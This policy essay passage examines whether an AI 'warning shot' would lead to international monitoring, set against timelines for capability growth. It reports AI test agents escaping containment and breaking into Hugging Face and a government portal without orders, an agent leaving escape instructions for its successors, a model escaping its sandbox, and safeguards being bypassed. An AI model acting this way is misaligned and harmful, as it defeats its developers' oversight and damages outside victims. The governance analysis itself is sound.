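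A hypothetical timetable shows how little time governments could have to respond. Suppose the leading companies build a system with a dangerous ability, and models that anyone can download match it 12 months later. Somebody misuses the ability six months after the first system is built. If governments agree on controls five months after the misuse, the controls arrive a month before the downloadable models. If governments take nine months, the controls arrive three months after those models, when thousands of people have already copied them and nobody can recall them.

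A late agreement could still cover the next generation of systems, which would need large data centres to train. It would prevent later dangers but not the one that frightened governments into signing it.

### How far would AI move before a signature?

Some of the people most worried about AI think little time is left. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to the magazine, dates this early are unusual even among people who fear that AI could end civilisation, most of whom expect the gravest dangers in a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi takes the possibility of AI far beyond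 human ability in 2027 seriously, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

Much of this alarm followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's own help with the work. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does, but AI that speeds up its own development might depend less on spending.

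Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A rival government would have to take the finding on trust.

METR also measures AI progress in a way that can be compared with the pace of diplomacy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's "time horizon" as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the tasks are mostly in software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length has doubled every four months. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as seven months.

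If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. The table applies this to four past agreements, starting from a horizon of four hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model of early 2026, could complete tasks of that length 80 per cent of the time.

| Agreement | Months from shock to signature | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | What a 4-hour task becomes at the faster rate |
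|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 9.5 hours |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 19 hours |
| Montreal Protocol | 28 | 16 times | 128 times | 13 working weeks |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | More than 60, to adoption only | More than 380 times | More than 32,000 times | More than 60 working years |

Governments signed the Chernobyl conventions quickly enough that AI would not have changed very much in the meantime. But the IAEA's stricter inspections came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, which is long enough for 18 doublings at four months each. Negotiations might also have to wait while investigators found out what had happened. The FBI, for example, took almost seven years to name the sender of the anthrax letters.

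Whether monitoring would come in time depends on the gap in capability between the AI that causes the first scare and the AI that could cause a catastrophe. At the faster rate, a 28-month negotiation would be quick enough only if the gap were at least seven doublings of task length, while a five-month negotiation would need a gap of just over one. Nobody knows how wide the gap is, or whether task length is a good way to measure it.

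### How far to trust the extrapolation

A trend in test results is unlikely to continue for five years, so the last row of the table is not a forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, once it made up a large share of their computing budgets.

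Errors in the measurements matter less than they might seem to. METR's tests are running out of tasks that are hard enough, and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, or only about six weeks of progress at the faster rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress.

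A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Using internal company figures, Naam found that AI reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards. An estimate based on the test results was 33 times OpenAI's figure. If the length of tasks AI could complete were growing as fast in real work as in tests, real work would lag the tests by only about 20 months. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly in real work, because OpenAI's figure rose much less from June to October than the trend predicted.

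The picture is different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

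The relevant figure depends on the danger. A company that wants AI to run a project without supervision needs reliability, but an attacker who can keep trying may not need it. At a 35 per cent success rate, five independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

Models that can complete longer tasks do not necessarily have better judgement either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. An AI planning a catastrophe by itself would probably need this kind of judgement, though a person using AI as an assistant could supply it.

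The table also assumes that nobody slows AI development while diplomats negotiate. The nuclear powers did suspend testing during the test-ban talks, from 1958 to 1961, though only after a rush of tests.

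## What did governments do after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents also broke into other sites, including an Australian government data portal. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability. He said roughly 700 of them took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had ordered. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations, and Meta disclosed a case on 6 August, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026).

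Some of the obstacles that could stop an AI accident from changing policy were absent in these break-ins. OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, so no government had to search a rival's laboratory for the cause, and politicians learned of the break-ins within days. But the damage was small, so governments had less reason to accept burdensome measures.

### Bills, letters and hearings in Washington

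On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the makers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of "catastrophic harm" (Stan 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

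Rep. Ted Lieu's AI bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved. In Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK's AI Security Institute, says most existing AI rules have the same gap because they do not cover what companies do with their models internally.

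On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The attorneys general cited reports of earlier warning signs inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions of itself on how to escape.

By 10 September, senators from both parties were close to introducing an AI safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). They were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation on AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under this plan, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking such steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also block unsafe models, and federal law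 would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The Senate subcommittee heard Painter and other witnesses on 30 September. Altman declined to appear. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst, a Republican, objected that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents run loose. Neither senator could know what China would do. Ernst's objection is therefore also an argument for international monitoring, since an American pause would be easier to defend if each country could check on the other.

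Three Democratic senators introduced another bill in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new majority takes over in January 2027 and intends to address AI's worst harms, judging by the title of the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

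The election made a domestic law more likely, but it raised the chances of a treaty much less. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house. If everyone voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and only the president can negotiate one.

In September the White House also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" and the government could block models it considered unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei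 said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He opposed a full halt, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China reached their first agreement on AI incidents about nine weeks after OpenAI's admission. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, both governments said they would set up a channel to deal with such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. American officials had announced plans for the channel before the two leaders met,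 according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The channel is meant for a situation like the Australian break-in, but with China as the victim. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that agents found inside the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A quick call could help, but the government receiving it would still have to take the caller's word for what had happened.

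The agreement said little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) By contrast, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents lists what a state must report. The channel therefore belongs at step 1 on the intrusiveness scale and would reach step 2 only if the two governments added a duty to notify.

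Trump soon played down what he had agreed to, saying on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But preparations for the dialogue continued. In early November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

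On 19 November Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," though he conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed care (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* has a long extract). Xi met Trump that day and called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

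But Trump also told Fox News that day that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety and wanted to work together on sensible rules, according to *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung* (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026). Trump may object to international bodies but not to a bargain with one other leader, or he may have been inconsistent. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. The difference matters less for monitoring than it seems, because Xi asked for coordination and the published accounts do not mention any offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

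The Shenzhen meeting ended without a major breakthrough, though the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

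The understanding goes beyond the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that earlier understanding in writing. Neither understanding provides a way to check compliance, which would be hard even with inspectors, because a commander who approves every recommendation a machine makes is still technically "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA he expected deadly AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

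### Europe, Australia and the international forums

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the act allows it to fine these companies from August 2026. No other international authority comes as close to inspecting AI. But the Commission's powers apply because companies want to sell in Europe, and governments had set the August 2026 date two years before the break-ins.

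In August 2025, eleven months before the break-ins, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, neither of which has inspectors.

Australia was in a position a little like Sweden's after Chernobyl, since a problem that began in another country had reached its territory. But the United States is Australia's ally, and an intrusion into a data portal was much less frightening than fallout. On 15 November, Australia, the United States and eight other countries, but not China, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The group could agree on who gets advanced technology, but without China it could not reassure either leading AI power about the other.

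Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said at APEC that the lack of global AI governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He had no obvious forum in which to pursue them. Great-power rivalry overshadowed AI at the summit, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026).

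The next opportunity was the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, due in mid-December 2026. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) reported that the United States, as host, had cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technological innovation. The narrowing had begun before the break-ins. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported on 1 July that Washington had already hollowed out the agenda. Any progress on AI in Miami was therefore more likely to come from a fourth meeting that year between Trump and Xi than from the G20 as a whole.

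### How far up the scale did the measures go?

The intrusiveness scale does not cover purely national laws, so the last column of the table shows where such a law would fall if states owed the same duties to one another.

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 | Step between states | Equivalent step within one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | In committee | None | 2: companies report incidents |
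| Senate plan for a duty of care, September | Proposal | None | 3: companies show what precautions they take |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | None | None |
| US–China incident channel, September | Agreed, with details unsettled | 1 | Not applicable |
| US–China dialogue, September | Agreed | 1 | Not applicable |
| Military understanding, November | Unwritten | None | Not applicable |
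| Amodei's proposal, November | Proposal | None | 6: evaluators work inside companies |

The proposals that came closest to intrusive monitoring were all domestic, and none had become law. The only new arrangements between rivals were at step 1. Governments adopted a familiar remedy, an emergency hotline, instead of designing an inspectorate. This fits the pattern of earlier crises, when the quickest agreements were usually among the least intrusive.

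Domestic rules could still help with international monitoring later. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot vouch for them to a rival or show inspectors where to look. Evaluators who had worked inside American companies for a few years would also know what an inspector needs to see. But China would want its own or neutral people involved.

### What did the break-ins cause?

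The Kill Switch Act, the August letters and the September hearing were clearly responses to the break-ins. So was a lawsuit filed on 29 September, in which a campaign group asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. In November, House members from both parties founded a caucus that will help establish the causes of future AI failures.

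Other measures had earlier origins. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal on safety reports, audits and states' power to regulate AI, grew out of a June draft. By the week before OpenAI's admission, the White House was reviewing a proposal for a self-regulatory body for AI companies, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

The Trump administration had changed its position before July. In February it told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI safety bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump ordered the government to strengthen its networks and invited AI companies to let it test new models 30 days before release, though the order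 ruled out mandatory licensing.

Later that week the government went further and imposed export controls on both Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos meant for the public, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls after two weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. The controls were more forceful than anything the administration is known to have done to an AI company in response to the July break-ins.

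A demonstration of AI's abilities therefore seems to have influenced the White House more than the accident did. One explanation is that Mythos threatened American banks and government networks, while the break-ins embarrassed an American company. Another is that officials had already acted in June and saw less need to act again. The episodes were too close together to tell these explanations apart. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, thought the Hugging Face break-in might not lead to regulation by itself but would add to Mythos's effect. If so, some of the July response was a delayed reaction to Mythos in April.

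The influence of the break-ins is hardest to judge for the US–China channel. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, the Chinese account of the September summit referred to continuing an AI dialogue, and the White House mentioned the "next" meeting, so the dialogue wasn't new. The line for incidents was new, and the governments were planning it soon after several incidents had made the news. The break-ins probably explain the line's purpose and perhaps its timing, but the two governments were already willing to talk.

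The strictest new American limits on Chinese AI that autumn came amid a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, not in response to the break-ins. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule could make Beijing more suspicious of any later plan to monitor AI by tracking chips.

### Did public opinion change?

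*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This figure combines two subjects. Data centres raise local questions about electricity, water and land, so the figure would count a voter angry about a power bill together with one afraid of rogue agents.

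Americans were already uneasy about AI before the break-ins. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about it in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Together with the exit poll, these surveys show that concern was widespread both before and after the break-ins. They don't show how much the break-ins added, because the exit poll asked a different question, and only of voters. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question in June and August.

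The election result is weak evidence too, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. In Utah, the Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed defeated a sitting state senator in a primary on 23 June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. His stance on AI safety evidently did not stop Republican voters from choosing him even before the break-ins, though they may have been voting on other issues.

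### Why did this incident get attention when earlier ones had not?

Digital Spirits lists several events in the preceding nine months that could have served as warnings:

- **November 2025:** Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several attacks.
- **December 2025 to February 2026:** an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
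- **April 2026:** Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.
- **1 July 2026:** a security firm described what it believed was the first criminal extortion attack that AI had run from start to finish.

Its explanation is that people pay attention when someone with authority tells them an event matters. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the July break-ins prominently, but the Mythos escape was described deep in a 244-page technical document. Most of the details about Mexico came from less well-known security firms rather than Anthropic.

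This can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic did publicise the Chinese attacks of November 2025, and they reached front pages, but Congress held one hearing and the subject faded. The July case was different because nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Politicians can blame foreign hackers for an attack, but when a company's own agents carry one out, they have to ask whether the company can control its products, and they can question someone within their jurisdiction.

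Location probably mattered too. The victims in Mexico suffered far more than Hugging Face did, but they were not constituents of anyone in Congress, whereas Hugging Face is based in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco. The attack on Hugging Face also came when officials were already worried about Mythos, which supports Kingdon's view that events have more effect when they confirm an existing suspicion.

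Companies still controlled much of what politicians knew. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was behind it. The public learned the answer only when OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents might never be reported. Compulsory reporting would address this within a country, but the new channel between rival governments would not oblige them to disclose incidents.

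### Was it too small to count as a near-catastrophe?

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some of its credentials. It found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that other developers download. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

If the agents had altered those public files and thousands of companies had installed them, the repairs might have been very expensive, but the result would still have fallen far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The break-in was therefore a small, limited disaster rather than a near-catastrophe. It counts as a warning shot because it made a larger danger plain. OpenAI failed to contain agents that it was testing for dangerous abilities, and the same failure with more capable agents could do much more harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told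 senators that people may not be so lucky next time.

People could also draw a reassuring lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion. The company detected it largely with its own AI tools and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. People who focus on this success may conclude that defenders can cope, while those who focus on the escape may conclude that developers cannot. The experiments by Tinsley and her colleagues suggest that people would take different precautions depending on which of these the incident is described as showing.

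The closest nuclear parallel is Three Mile Island, which led to domestic reform but no treaty. Some security experts had predicted that governments would not regulate AI until it had an accident of that kind. Four months after the July break-ins, the American response looked similar, except that Congress had not yet passed any reform. The break-ins were a weak test of whether a near-catastrophe would lead to inspections, because even people who believe it would might not expect an accident this small to do so.

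A smaller case came closer to a true near-miss, though not a global one. An attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI steered the attacker towards the network that runs the physical equipment, a target it picked out without being asked, according to Digital Spirits. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the Senate subcommittee that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, and that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. The attack could have harmed people who rely on the water supply, but it drew much less attention than the break-in at Hugging Face.

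## How could a shock provoke the wrong response?

The attacks of September 2001 made American leaders ready to act, as people hope a warning shot will. Within two years the United States had invaded two countries, spent heavily on defences against germ weapons and begun secretly collecting records of Americans' phone calls. Some of these responses missed the attackers, and others may have added to the danger. Governments can also respond to a fright by racing to build the dangerous technology themselves, or by adopting an easy remedy that does not address the problem.

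### Iraq and the wrong target

Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers in the September 11th attacks were Saudi and none was Iraqi. Yet within hours, according to an aide's notes, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to know whether the evidence was good enough to strike Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden. In October 2002 Congress authorised a war against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, five months after the invasion, 69 per cent of Americans said Saddam had probably been involved in the attacks. The official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on an operation, and American search teams found no stocks of banned weapons. By the end of 2011 the war had killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

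The threat of war brought inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. In less than four months they carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes, but the United States invaded anyway. Intrusive monitoring can prevent a war only if frightened governments believe reassuring results, and a recent attack makes them less willing to do so.

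Fear also lowers the standard of proof. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. A government that acts on suspicions of that strength will be wrong 99 times out of 100. That may be acceptable if acting means sending inspectors, but not if it means going to war. In his "easy nukes" story, Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

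Governments are most likely to pick the wrong target when the real attacker is hard to find and an old enemy is easy to find. After September 11, al-Qaeda offered few targets to bomb, whereas Iraq had an army, a capital and a record of hiding weapons. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so its supporters could present it as a response to the attacks, as Kingdon would have expected. After an AI attack of uncertain origin, a government could similarly blame an old enemy, which might have nuclear weapons.

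### More laboratories for dangerous germs

The anthrax letters of 2001 led the United States to do much more research on the germs it feared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in 2007 that the country had gone from 5 laboratories at the highest level of containment before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned. The letters were not the only cause of the growth. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), which also covers laboratories one containment level down, dates the start of the expansion to the 1990s and its acceleration to 2001.

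More laboratories mean more chances of an accident. If each one had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting a dangerous germ escape, 5 laboratories would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one escape over 20 years, and 15 would have about a 26 per cent chance.

More high-containment laboratories also mean more people with access to the germs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009), the new laboratories might improve the response to an attack but could also make one more likely by supplying materials or training. The FBI's claim that the anthrax came from an army scientist gave an example of this risk, and GAO noted new concern about misuse by insiders. If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack from inside a biodefence laboratory by building more such laboratories.

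Some scientists thought that tighter rules would do more harm than the laboratories. The virologist Peter Palese told The Scientist that researchers were already "oversighted enough". He argued that restrictions were driving good scientists away, and that adding more would not prevent accidents or stop a "mad scientist". He was probably right that rules have little effect on a determined insider, but accidents often come from poor procedures, which rules can improve. In July 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, stopped shipping its most hazardous materials after lapses involving anthrax and bird flu that may have exposed laboratory workers. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the Government Accountability Office called oversight of such laboratories fragmented and self-policing.

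Nobody knows whether the laboratory expansion made Americans safer overall. It produced research on vaccines and treatments, but agencies built laboratories to suit their own missions and budgets, and nobody had worked out how many the country needed. This kind of error is likely when defenders must handle the same dangerous things as attackers, money arrives quickly and no office is responsible for the total risk. AI developers also work with the danger they want to guard against, as OpenAI did when it tested its agents' ability to hack.

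### Powers that outlast the emergency

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. A court that considers surveillance requests in secret first approved the programme in May 2006, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The government's application relied heavily on a 2004 opinion in which the court had allowed another emergency power, the bulk collection of internet records.

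USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, but the government did not confirm the programme until June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. The board then reviewed the programme with access to classified material. According to Courthouse News, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It recommended ending the programme.

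Rachel Brand, one of two dissenters on the five-member board, argued that a programme can be worth keeping even if it has not yet been key to stopping an attack. This is a fair point about attacks, which are rare enough that a few years without a foiled plot prove little. But investigations are common, and the records had not made a difference to those either.

In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one that left the records with the phone companies until the NSA obtained a court order for them. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), the narrower programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Fifteen intelligence reports drew on the records, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of those two, the FBI vetted someone and took no further action.

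In July 2014 the same board judged that a different surveillance programme, which targeted foreigners abroad, had been valuable. The phone programme, by contrast, collected nearly everybody's records in the hope of finding a few suspects, and it survived for fourteen years largely because outsiders could not see how little it achieved. Officials' fear of blame also makes such powers last, because an official who ends a useless programme just before an attack may lose their career, while one who keeps it going is not punished.

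Powers over citizens seem to last longer than powers over other governments. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Iran stopped applying its stricter nuclear inspections, but the people whose calls the NSA recorded could not opt out. A shock might therefore leave behind a lot of domestic surveillance and very little international monitoring, nearly the opposite of what people hoping for a treaty want.

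### Racing in the name of defence

In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one. The American government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project, a programme to build the bomb first. Bostrom writes that many of its scientists justified their work by the German threat but carried on after Germany's defeat. Germany never came close to having a bomb, though Einstein and Szilard could not have known this in 1939. At the peak of the Cold War there were 70,000 nuclear warheads. Even a reasonable response to a warning can therefore start an arms race.

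A shock caused by AI could have a similar effect. "Defensive acceleration" means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better vaccines or software that finds security flaws so that people can fix them. The idea is sound if a technology favours defenders, but a model that finds security flaws is just as useful to attackers as to defenders.

The break-in at Hugging Face started an argument about this. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them. The staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the attack data and exposed credentials inside the company.

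Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders everywhere needed more powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. Others drew narrower lessons in the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. The analyst Shrenik Kothari warned against simply removing the safeguards and suggested controlling who gets which abilities. OpenAI did something like this by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users wider access.

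It matters whether defenders or attackers get access to a new model first. Suppose the model can find 200 unknown flaws in widely used software, and defenders can repair 10 a day. If defenders get it 20 days before attackers do, they can repair every flaw in time. If everybody gets it on the same day, attackers have an average of about 10 days to find each flaw before it is repaired. The safeguards that Hugging Face ran into could let an attacker with a downloaded model start before a defender who relied on a commercial one. Kothari's proposal would restore the defenders' lead, but Delangue's would remove it, because attackers could download the open models too.

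The incident also added to commercial rivalry. American companies and officials now had to worry that safeguards would drive customers to Chinese models, even though the agents that caused the trouble were American. A shock is most likely to speed up a race when the same tool can be used for attack and defence, and when a rival already has something nearly as good. Companies that sell the tool also have an interest in recommending more of it.

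### The easy remedy and the argument about hype

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows what can happen when governments settle for the easy part of a problem. The United States and the Soviet Union had set off about 570 nuclear test explosions by the end of that year, and they set off nearly 1,200 more afterward, all or almost all underground. The treaty removed most of the fallout, which was a benefit but also left the public with much less reason to care about the arms race.

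The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, thinks politicians were making a comparable mistake with the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In Klonick's view, OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, because it described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out. Klonick does not accuse the company of staging the incident, but thinks it took advantage of a crisis before selling shares to the public. Politicians who accept OpenAI's account will look for a way to switch off an overpowerful machine. But OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and, Klonick argues, set up its containment badly. No outsider was overseeing the company, it had no duty to disclose anything beforehand, and it was unclear who was liable.

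Klonick also worries about a hasty choice because the June export controls on Anthropic's models had already given the government something close to a kill switch, and because rules are hard to replace once companies have built their procedures around them. Klonick's example is the cookie notices on websites, which persist although people know they achieve little.

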